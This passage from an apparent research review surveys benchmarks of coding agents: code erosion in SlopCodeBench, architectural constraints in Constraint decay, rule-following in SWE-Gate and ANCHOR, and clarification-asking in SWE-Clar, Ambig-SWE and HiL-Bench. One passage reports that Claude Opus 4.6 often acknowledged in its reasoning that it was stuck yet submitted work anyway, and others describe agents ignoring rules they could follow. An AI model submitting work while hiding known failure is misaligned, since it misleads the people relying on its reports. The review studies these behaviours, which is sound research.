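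How well code is structured is a separate matter from whether it passes tests. In the original study, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called *forge*, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, its main function had 38 lines and used a standard library to read command options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and read the options itself, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. Its CC had risen from 13 to 92, which by the formula above raises its mass from about 80 to more than 1,400.

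### Agents' code and human code

Some erosion is normal in any software that people keep changing. Orlanski and colleagues therefore applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
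| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in the most popular projects. Some of the recent human code was probably written with help from AI, but erosion within projects rose only slightly after January 2024.

The gap is large, but the comparison is between different kinds of software. The agents wrote new programs from a sequence of demanding specifications, while the human projects were maintained codebases, many of them libraries and frameworks. Every checkpoint also adds a set of new features, whereas a commit may change a single line. If programmers worked through the same 36 problems, the results would show much more clearly whether people do better.

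It is also unclear how much erosion harms the agents' later work. Across the runs, erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

Agents got worse as problems went on. The share of checkpoints at which they passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Their earlier design choices may have caused this decline, but the later features may also be harder. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving some agents a clean, human-written program at each checkpoint and comparing them with agents working on their own code. Orlanski and colleagues left this out of the benchmark because replacing the code would cut the link between early decisions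 and later difficulties, but it would make a useful comparison group.

### Asking for better code

The researchers tested the simplest remedy, asking for cleaner code, by comparing an "anti-slop" prompt with a plain one on three models. The anti-slop prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults.

| Model | Erosion, plain → anti-slop | Strict score, plain → anti-slop | Cost per checkpoint, plain → anti-slop |
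|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project, so the model was already able to write less concentrated code. However, it also solved fewer checkpoints. A prompt that made agents plan before coding had a smaller effect on erosion and lowered the strict score of all three models. Code quality still mostly declined from checkpoint to checkpoint, though it started higher. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it began with.

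Measurements seem to work better than general advice. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that feedback on complexity removed nearly all the erosion that remained after a simple reminder. Feedback on test coverage (how much of the code the tests run) did not reduce erosion, and it increased erosion for three models.

Much of the improvement may have come from splitting functions into smaller ones, as in the voucher example. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion on SlopCodeBench remained when the researchers merged functions with only one caller back into that caller. Verbosity also fell for those models, however, so the feedback probably did more than improve the erosion score.

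Repeatedly asking an agent to *refactor* code, or improve its structure without changing its behavior, is less promising. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examined such requests and found that only 7.2% to 20.6% of the resulting changes, depending on the model, were recognizable refactoring steps such as moving or renaming a function. Most were ordinary edits or additions. The agents added more code than they removed and sometimes undid their own earlier work.

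### Where the complexity goes

A program that must apply sixty business rules has to contain them somewhere. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) tested whether instructions reduce complexity or only move it. The experiment avoids the main weakness of the chatbot illustration because the required features were the same every time.

Claude Opus 4.8 made sixty changes, one after another, to the part of a veterinary clinic's program that registers pet owners. It worked on two versions. In the first, built with the common Java framework Spring, the agent can add a rule by writing a few more lines in an existing function. In the second, built with a framework called OfficeFloor, a rule normally becomes a new small function, which a configuration file connects to the others. Sagenschneider ran each version ten times under each of five conditions, for a total of 6,000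 changes:

- the change request alone;
- the request plus a paragraph asking for well-structured code;
- an automatic quality check that could trigger one round of refactoring;
- a prompt that included the formula for scoring the structure;
- a second AI agent that reviewed each change, after which the first agent revised it.

Four measures of the finished program's complexity varied by only 7% to 20% across all ten combinations of version and condition, but the location of the complexity varied far more. In the Spring version, the most-changed file received 34% of all changes when the agent got only the request, but 12% when the prompt included the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, that share was 11% with the request alone, and the other prompts and the automatic check barely affected it. Only the AI reviewer, which recommended bringing related functions together, had a clear effect,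 raising the share to 15%.

Prompts can therefore change an architecture considerably, but how much depends on the structure the agent is working in. The evidence comes from one program in each framework, and Sagenschneider created one of the frameworks, OfficeFloor. The OfficeFloor version also came with a guide telling the agent to write small functions, which may explain some of its stability.

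A fresh agent that had to work out the business rules from the finished code recovered slightly more of them from the Spring version than from the OfficeFloor version. Changes to the Spring version also cost 15 cents less and took 48 seconds less on average. Keeping the rules together may make them easier to read, at least when there are no more than sixty. Sagenschneider concedes that the benefits of spreading code out might appear only later, or might be smaller than programmers tend to assume.

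Sagenschneider also objects to SlopCodeBench's erosion measure because it ignores where the complexity is. A self-contained function that checks a phone number has to make many decisions and may be reasonable, but the formula treats it just like an overgrown function that every new rule has to modify. With the request alone, 62% of the Spring version's mass above the threshold was in the one class (a unit of code that groups functions) that every rule had to modify, while none of OfficeFloor's was in the corresponding class. Yet the two versions' overall erosion scores did not differ reliably.

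With both structures, the agents kept breaking older rules while adding new ones correctly. Over the last twelve changes, at least 98% of new rules passed their own tests under every condition. But when the agents had only the request, the whole program passed all its tests only 27% of the time in Spring and 33% in OfficeFloor. With the AI reviewer, the figures were lower, at 3% and 12.5%. As in SlopCodeBench, though, the agents could not run the hidden tests to catch such faults.

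### Projects that people had already structured

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied what happened to real projects. They looked for *architectural smells*, which are warning signs in the way a program's parts depend on each other:

- packages, or groups of related code, that depend on each other in a circle;
- a package that depends on a less stable one;
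- a component with a great many connections in both directions;
- an oversized package that does too much.

One study matched 74 open-source Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of doing so. It followed each project for six months before and six months after the month of adoption, then compared how the two groups had changed, so that a trend affecting both would not count as an effect of the agents.

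The projects with agents gained 12.8% more code than would otherwise be expected, but their number of smells rose by only an estimated 1.1%. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines, and Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement in architecture.

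This result doesn't necessarily conflict with SlopCodeBench, because erosion concerns the inside of functions and smells mostly concern the connections between larger parts. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41%. They suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each part while respecting the boundaries between them, although nobody has tested this.

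The starting point may also matter. People had organised the Java projects long before agents began changing them, and some of those people presumably reviewed the agents' changes. In SlopCodeBench, the agent created the structure and had no reviewer. Sagenschneider's experiment fits this explanation. After sixty changes to an existing application, with the agent given only the request, the whole-program erosion score was only about 0.09 for Spring and 0.13 for OfficeFloor. But the experiment also differed from SlopCodeBench in programming language, model and type of program, so the low scores don't establish that the starting point made the difference.

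Larsen and Moghaddam did not study *greenfield projects* (new software), where the agent has the most influence over the architecture. The six months they studied may also be too short for damage to appear.

### Throwing the code away

Untidy code may matter less than it used to if an agent can rewrite a program in an afternoon, because a team could then replace bad code instead of living with it. Fowler (2026), in *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code*, argues that many decisions, such as the choice of a web framework, seemed architectural only because changing them meant expensive rewriting. For every other decision, Fowler proposes a test: "If I regenerated the system tomorrow and this changed, would I care?"

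Fowler's own example also involves payments and a ledger. Suppose only the accounting code may change the ledger, and an agent fixes a bug in refunds by having the payment service write directly to the ledger's storage. The tests pass and the code is shorter, but the payment service now changes the ledger, which somebody had deliberately ruled out. An automatic check on which parts of the code may depend on which would reject the change, and the agent would have to find another solution.

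On this view, the 240-line main function in *forge* might not matter much, since nobody would miss it after a rewrite. The boundary around the ledger would matter more than before, because when code is easy to rewrite, a boundary is easy to remove by accident. A team would have to record its boundaries, its guarantees and the reasons for them outside the code.

Fowler admits that programs cannot yet fully check the quality of a design. They can easily check which package depends on which, but no automatic test reliably shows whether a design is coherent or whether the next ten changes will be easy. For now, Fowler thinks people need to read the code.

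The argument also depends on agents being able to rewrite a system without losing anything, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents had to redesign the crash-prone live-collaboration system of Proof, a shared-document product. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89 and 96 for the human senior engineers. The result is impressive but comes from a single codebase.

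Agents did much worse when the new version had to behave exactly like the old one. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) set 20 tasks in which an agent had to move a whole project to different technology, such as another programming language. Only 28 of 520 runs passed every stage of testing, and 13 of the tasks had no accepted solution. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 47 out of 100. Many runs failed narrowly. An audit confirmed that the agent had really carried out the move in 340 runs, and 58% of these passed at least 99% of a fixed set of checks, but only 26% passed them all.

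A rewrite that preserves 99% of a program's behavior can be unacceptable if the remaining 1% includes the rule against booking a sale twice. The old code contains that rule, even if nobody remembers why. Once a team throws the code away, the rule survives only if a test or document records it or someone on the team remembers to ask for it.

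## Agents given explicit architectural rules

When a team writes down its architecture, a coding agent does not have to guess it, so missing information is a less likely cause if the agent still fails. Several experiments in 2026 gave agents *structural constraints*, which are requirements on how code is organised rather than what it does, and examined both the structure and the behavior of the resulting code.

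### One program under more and more rules

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the server for Conduit, a demonstration blogging site, many times under different rules. Every prompt contained the same 500-line specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the requests a server accepts and the answers it must return. The specification covered 19 operations, such as posting an article or following another user.

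Every prompt also named one of eight web frameworks, which supply ready-made code for handling requests. The researchers could then add up to three structural constraints:

- The code must have four layers, each in its own folder, for handling requests, business logic, data access and the data objects themselves. A layer may depend only on the one below it.
- The program must store its data in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
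- The program must use a particular *object-relational mapper* (ORM), a library that lets programmers treat database records as ordinary objects instead of writing queries by hand.

Ten combinations of these constraints, including one with no constraints, made 80 greenfield tasks across the eight frameworks. After each run, 291 checks sent requests to the server and inspected its responses, so they would work with any internal structure. Separate programs searched the code for the required layers, database and ORM, and a run that broke a constraint scored zero.

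Eight pairings of a model with a harness passed more than half of the behavior checks without structural constraints. With all three constraints, their scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Dente and colleagues report the same figure in the October 2026 conference version.

To limit costs, the researchers tested three of the models on only 16 of the tasks, adding one constraint at a time. The harnesses were OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent.

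| Model and harness | No structural constraints | Layers | Layers and PostgreSQL | Layers, PostgreSQL and ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

Each figure is an average of only 12 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 did better when it had to use an ORM, perhaps because the rule made it clearer how the program was meant to access the data. Programs that passed every check were much rarer than these averages suggest. Under all three constraints, MiniMax-M2.5 with OpenHands passed 78.6% of the checks on average, but only one run in 12 passed them all.

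The agents mostly followed the rules, building the layers and connecting the database, but their programs worked less well. The average loss is still 28 points when the structural checks are left out and only behavior counts. The structural checks were lenient, however. A program could pass with three of the four layers, and listing the Python ORM among the required packages counted as using it, so the agents may have broken more rules than the checks found.

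### What the loss consists of

Missing information about the project can't explain this loss. The specification was the same every time, and the prompt stated each added rule, including the database password. An agent given three constraints had more information about what the researchers wanted than an agent given none, but still did worse.

Much of the 30-point loss comes from having to write a harder program, so it doesn't show that agents are bad at following an architecture. Dente and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single constraint. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average and requiring SQLite by 14.3, while requiring layers lowered them by 9.1 and requiring an ORM by about one point, which is within the margin of error. A database requirement adds work as well as structure, because without it an agent could keep the articles in memory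 and avoid tables and queries. The nine-point drop for layers is therefore a better estimate of the effect of a purely architectural rule, and MiniMax-M2.5 lost nothing when it had to use layers. Human programmers would probably make more mistakes with a database too, but the study did not test any.

Database code also accounted for many of the errors. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify 222 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.5, and a person who checked 50 of its detailed labels agreed with 49. In about 71% of the failures, the server started and accepted the right requests but behaved incorrectly. Roughly 45% of these logic errors, or just under a third of all the failures, involved the data layer. Either a query returned the wrong records, or the agent misused the database library and the program crashed. In the shop's case, a faulty query might count some payments twice in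 the day's total.

The choice of framework made a large difference as well. These are the average scores of three models, each with both harnesses, across all levels of constraint:

| Framework | Language | Behavior checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Express | JavaScript | 51.4% |
| Koa | JavaScript | 50.7% |
| Flask | Python | 49.3% |
| aiohttp | Python | 38.4% |
| Fastify | JavaScript | 31.7% |
| Django | Python | 25.4% |
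| FastAPI | Python | 24.2% |
| Hono | JavaScript | 18.5% |

Dente and colleagues point out that Express, Koa and Flask leave little implicit, whereas Django and FastAPI do a lot automatically, following conventions that the code doesn't spell out. They suspect that Hono did badly because it needs an adapter that rarely appears in training data. These explanations are plausible, but the ranking depended on the agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63% of the checks in FastAPI with one harness and 29% with the other. A company that already runs on Django can't easily switch to Flask to suit an agent, so it may have to accept more errors or check the code more carefully.

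Another 20 tasks began with existing Conduit servers that had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM. The researchers removed features such as comments, and the agent had to restore them by working out the project's conventions from the remaining code. GPT-5.2 fully solved 50% or 55% of these tasks, depending on the harness, and no other model reached 50%. Agents therefore struggle with existing software as well as new software, but there were no matching tasks in a simpler codebase to measure how much of the difficulty came from the structure.

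### When an architecture document helps

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) reports a large benefit from giving agents a written description of the architecture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task-management server six times, three times from a list of features alone and three times from the same list plus a description of the architecture. The description divided the server into seven parts and required its services to communicate through a shared message channel rather than call each other directly. A language model then scored the code from 1 to 10.

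| Measure | Features only | With the architecture description |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Obeys the stated rules | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Overall score | 5.08 | 8.42 |
| Specified requests with code to handle them | 100% | 100% |
| Automatic check of the architecture | 96.8% | 100% |

Without the description, the agent never built the message channel, which nobody had asked for. Much of the improvement therefore shows only that the agent could not guess a design it had not seen. The higher code quality is more interesting, but it comes from three runs on each side, the judge was the same model that wrote the code, and the automatic check showed almost no difference.

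This result is compatible with *Constraint decay* because the two experiments measured different things. Canedo mainly checked whether the code matched the design, and the agents in Dente and colleagues' study also mostly built the required structure. Their losses appeared in tests of whether the program still gave the right answers. Canedo's automatic measures counted the requests that had code to handle them but didn't check whether the answers were correct. Canedo's server also kept all its data in memory, which avoided the database errors that were common in the other study. An architecture document can thus help an agent build the intended structure but do little to prevent mistakes inside it.

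Canedo also gave six models the same architecture in five formats, from ordinary prose to program code that declares each part's functions. For Sonnet 4.6, the average scores for the five formats differed by only 0.17 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, wrote code for a third of the specified requests when given prose and for all of them when given the declarations. Every format contained the same information, so Gemini's difficulty with the prose version was in using that information.

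Rules that a machine can check may help agents more than better-worded rules. Canedo cites an experiment called CodeSpec, in which agents succeeded on 71.8% of complex tasks when the specification was a set of automatic checks they could run as they worked, and on 43.8% when it was text.

### Rules from real code reviews

A company's rules are usually less tidy than four layers and a database, and many come up only when a reviewer objects to a particular change. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking and converting data, wanted the library to leave out certain extra fields when it writes data. The first version did this, but it changed a public data format, and a reviewer warned that the change could break programs that relied on the old one. The reviewer suggested an optional parameter instead, and the contributor adopted it. The first version would pass a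 test that checks whether the fields disappear but fail one that checks whether the old format still works.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, turned such objections into 303 tasks in 75 open-source Python projects:

1. A language model collected explicit requests from reviewers' comments. Automatic filters removed those about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any that were too vague to check.
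2. The model kept a request only if somebody could plausibly fix the original problem and still ignore it.
3. An agent looked for a place in a suitable project where the same rule would make sense. It planted a bug there, then wrote one test for the bug and another for the rule.
4. The agent also wrote two repairs, one that fixed the bug but broke the rule and one that satisfied both tests.

The two repairs show that a bug fix can satisfy the rule but does not always do so. The researchers inspected every task that passed the automatic checks.

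They then ran four models on each task twice, once with the rule in the prompt and once without it.

| Model | Repairs that fixed the bug, rule shown | Of these, repairs that obeyed the rule | Share that obeyed, rule shown | Share that obeyed, rule not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 70.5% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 64.2% | 50.7% |
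| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 46.4% | 20.8% |
| All four | 644 | 423 | 66% | 51% |

Of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 broke a rule that was in the prompt. About two thirds of successful repairs obeyed the rule when the agent had seen it, compared with about half when it had not (last two columns). Missing information therefore accounts for only some of the violations.

Showing models the rule also made some of them worse at fixing the bug. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 71.6% to 61.7%, although GPT-5.5's barely changed. He et al. suggest that the extra requirement may lead an agent away from a simpler repair. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

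Most of these rules are narrower than an architecture decision. About half concern error reporting, such as requiring the message to name the unsupported data type. GPT-5.5 did worse on rules that reached beyond the reported bug. It followed 63% of the rules that required a more general fix, compared with 82% of those about distinguishing missing values from empty ones. Architectural rules usually apply across many files, so they may be closer in difficulty to the rules requiring a general fix, but *SWE-Gate* did not test this directly.

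### Passing tests and respecting a design

Some rules are difficult to turn into tests. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django in which a developer stopped a database query from returning duplicates by adding a call to `distinct()`. The tests passed and the project accepted the change, but later reversed it because `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly in PostgreSQL. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until developers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When the researchers gave the original problem to an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed every test, so the bad solution, like the shop's abandoned queue, looked fine to anyone who did not know its history.

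The SWE-Shield benchmark links 495 reported problems in six projects to 1,787 design constraints. Language models extracted the constraints from past review discussions, and human annotators confirmed that each one was relevant. Three language models then voted on whether an agent's patch followed the constraints. Human experts agreed with the verdict in about 81% of a sample. The vote is therefore less dependable than a test, but it covers rules that no test checks.

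The agents did not see the design constraints at first. On the problems from Django and the mathematics library SymPy, they passed the tests at least 70% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches respected all applicable constraints. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to respecting the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never exceeded 0.12. On the other four projects, for example, about 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that passed the tests satisfied the applicable constraints, as did about 48% of those that failed.

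A test suite therefore can't replace a design review, which is consistent with maintainers refusing to merge some patches that pass every test. The constraints are also an imperfect standard, since Yu and colleagues found that some human-written patches that the projects accepted broke them too.

The researchers next showed the agents the constraints for each problem and had them revise their patches. The share of patches with at least one violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it stayed above 30% for every model. One revised patch was supposed to reuse existing functions, but it did so only in some situations and still contained its own version for others. Every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after the revision. The study had no comparison group that revised patches without seeing the constraints, so some of these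 changes may come from making a second attempt.

### Longer lists of rules

Real instructions often contain many rules at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measured the effect of adding more across 15 models. With *k* constraints in the prompt, the average chance of satisfying any one of them was about

72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

This gives 72% for a single constraint and about 29% for each of twelve. Each added constraint multiplied the weakest model's rate by 0.72 and the strongest model's by 0.98.

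In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents an average of eight rules for each of 358 programming tasks. A language model wrote the rules, following categories the researchers had drawn from developers' real requests to agents. A single instruction might require the agent to limit its changes to one folder, reproduce a bug before fixing it, and add a new test before the final report.

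Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 19 combinations of model and harness. It followed 70.1% of the individual rules but satisfied the whole checklist on only 19.0% of the tasks. The second figure understates how well agents do. A checklist has nearly ten items, counting those about the order or priority of rules, so an agent that passed 95% of them would complete only about 60% of the lists if its failures were independent. An agent also fails the checklist if it breaks a less important rule to follow a more important one, even when the instructions call for that. Engineers who audited a sample judged about 6% of the rules infeasible. If such rules are spread evenly, more than a third of the tasks contain at least one.

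*ANCHOR* is only partly about architecture, since more than half of its rules concern testing, the order of work or the extent of the changes. Agents followed about 64% of the implementation rules, which would include most architectural choices, but only 41% of the rules about reporting their work.

Unlike in *Constraint decay*, the added rules hardly affected whether agents completed the task. Across 14 combinations, completion rose by an average of 0.7 points, though it fell by 1.7 for Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that most of these rules restrict how an agent works and don't require it to build anything as demanding as a database layer. Another is that an agent can ignore a rule and still fix the bug. A language model that analyzed the failures to follow the rules attributed 38% to the agent not noticing the rule, 22% to giving it too little weight, and 5% to a lack of ability. Zhu and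 colleagues caution that these labels are guesses from the outside. If they are roughly right, in many of the failures the agent had the rule in its prompt and was able to follow it, but did not.

Where a team puts its rules may matter too. According to *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), over a long exchange agents follow rules in a project's policy files better than rules in the user's messages. That only helps if the rules are right. Context files can contain rules that the code already breaks, a mismatch that Ghimire and Damian studied.

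### Whether newer models do better

Stronger models follow more rules, but the differences among the best ones are small. In *ANCHOR*, Opus 4.8 followed 70.1% of individual rules and the older GPT-5.3-Codex 68.9%. The gap was wider for full checklists, of which Opus completed 19.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex 12.3%. The harness can matter more than the model. GPT-5.4-Mini followed 60.1% of the rules in one harness and 32.4% in another.

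None of these studies tested the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. *Constraint decay* is the most likely to be out of date, because its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.2 and many of its failures were ordinary database mistakes, which a more capable model would make less often. The agents could start their servers but did not have the 291 checks, and a newer agent might write more thorough tests of its own. Dente and colleagues have published their tasks and checks, so other researchers can measure how much of the 30-point loss remains with newer models.

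## Agents given incomplete client requirements

In *Constraint decay*, every prompt contained a 500-line specification that set out exactly what the program had to do. A client who commissions software usually provides much less detail, and the developer has to find out the rest. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using 100 tasks adapted from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000.

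The agent receives the client's incomplete request and a folder of files, which sometimes includes a simple working program. The test then has four steps:

1. The agent reads the files and questions a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes but can't start building. Another model checks each reply before the agent sees it.
2. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs.
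3. In one run, the agent builds the software without further help. The task counts as passed only if the program passes every test.
4. In the other run, the agent answers questions about the requirements, about five per task and 512 in total. A language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

The runs are separate because a question can reveal a requirement. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund learns that some do not.

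| Model | Tasks passed | Individual requirements met | Score on the questions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
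| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

The margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order of the top models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra helped write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it, although two human reviewers checked them. Many failures were partial, and on the tasks Astra failed, it still met about two thirds of the requirements on average.

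Agents could organise the code however they liked, and nobody graded its structure, so the results are about the information an architecture depends on rather than the architecture itself.

### The same tasks with more and less information

Li and colleagues also ran the two cheapest models under three conditions. The agent could not ask questions, could question the client as usual, or received the complete requirements at the start.

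| Tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Complete requirements raised Luna's score by 69 points, while letting it ask questions raised the score by 43 points, or 62% of that gain. For Flash, the gains were 66 points with complete requirements and 34 points with questions, or 52%. Only the available information changed, so missing information accounts for most of the failures when the agents could not ask.

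Luna still failed 25 tasks with the complete requirements. It scored 93% on the questions in that condition, so it had understood most of what the client wanted. These failures probably came mainly from a lack of skill. A stronger model would presumably fail fewer tasks, but the researchers did not test one under all three conditions.

The 26-point gap between agents that could question the client and agents that had all the requirements is harder to interpret. The agents lacked information, but they could have obtained it by asking, so the gap also reflects a failure of skill. Across the nine models, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end of a typical conversation, and the agents decided when to stop. However, the simulated client made their task harder because it was instructed to refuse general requests for the whole specification and ask the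 agent to pick a topic.

With complete requirements, Luna passed more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did after asking questions (75% against 67%), although the difference could be due to chance. A better brief may help as much as a much more expensive model, but the table does not include the cost of writing the brief.

### Why the differences don't explain each failure

The 26 tasks for Luna are a net difference, and some other tasks may have passed after asking but failed with the complete requirements. We therefore can't conclude that 26 of Luna's tasks failed for lack of information and 25 for lack of skill.

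In another experiment with the same models, Luna passed 49 tasks when it asked all its questions before building the software, and 26 when it could keep asking while it built. The net difference was 23 tasks, but the result changed for 37. Thirty passed only when all the questions came first, and seven passed only when Luna could ask throughout. Some of these changes were probably due to luck, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

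A task can also fail for two reasons at once. Suppose an agent doesn't know the shop's refund rule and writes a faulty database query. If an experimenter supplies only the rule, the task still fails, so the missing rule seems not to matter, but the task would also fail if only the query were fixed. To assign causes, the experimenter would have to repeat each task several times under each condition and examine the individual faults.

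GPT-6 Astra's programs failed about 11% of all requirements, but in the separate question run Astra described roughly two thirds of those correctly. Luna and Flash correctly described only about one third of the requirements their programs failed. Astra, the strongest model, therefore seems to fail mostly in turning requirements it knows into code, while the cheaper Luna and Flash more often seem to understand the requirements incompletely. This evidence is indirect, because a question can prompt an agent to work out something it overlooked while coding.

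In one such case, Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted every input to a list. This turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared.

### Why an agent guesses when it could ask

Training and testing often don't penalise an agent for guessing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that ordinary coding benchmarks provide complete instructions and check only the finished work. If a detail is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asks. Training that rewards completed tasks also doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

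Models have also learned so much common practice that they can nearly always supply a plausible default. If the requirements omit how many times the shop wants to retry a failed payment, an agent can choose three, and the program will still run.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models ask for clarification. They took 500 problem reports from Python projects and had GPT-4o write vaguer versions. Without encouragement, the models almost never asked questions about the vague reports. The researchers then gave each model a mixture of complete and vague reports. They told the models either that they could ask questions if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt).

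| Model | Asked about a complete report, neutral → strong | Did not ask about a vague one, neutral → strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% → 3% | 44% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% → 36% | 81% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% → 93% | 57% → 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, while Qwen never asked. Of these models, all now old, only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects. When questions were made compulsory, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, so it could use answers well once it had them.

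HiL-Bench tested newer ones on gaps that often become visible only during the work. People removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 tasks, half of them changes to software and half database queries. For example, a task might not state which value a program should return when it can't read a file. Agents could question a simulated colleague at any time. These are the results for the software tasks, with a task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

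| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The study's design partly explains the collapse. Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that an agent could not guess, and completing a task required the missing information for all of its gaps. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 13% of the time. The share of gaps that each model asked about is a fairer measure, but it is also low.

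The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing from the requirements, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can change this behavior. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its results on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. The test sets had only 30 tasks each.

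HiL-Bench also provides evidence on when an agent should ask. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. In SWE-Clar, where agents could also inspect the files first, they did better when they finished asking before they started to build. A sensible order may therefore be to investigate, ask and then build, though some gaps will appear only once there is a program to run.

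### Getting an answer and using it

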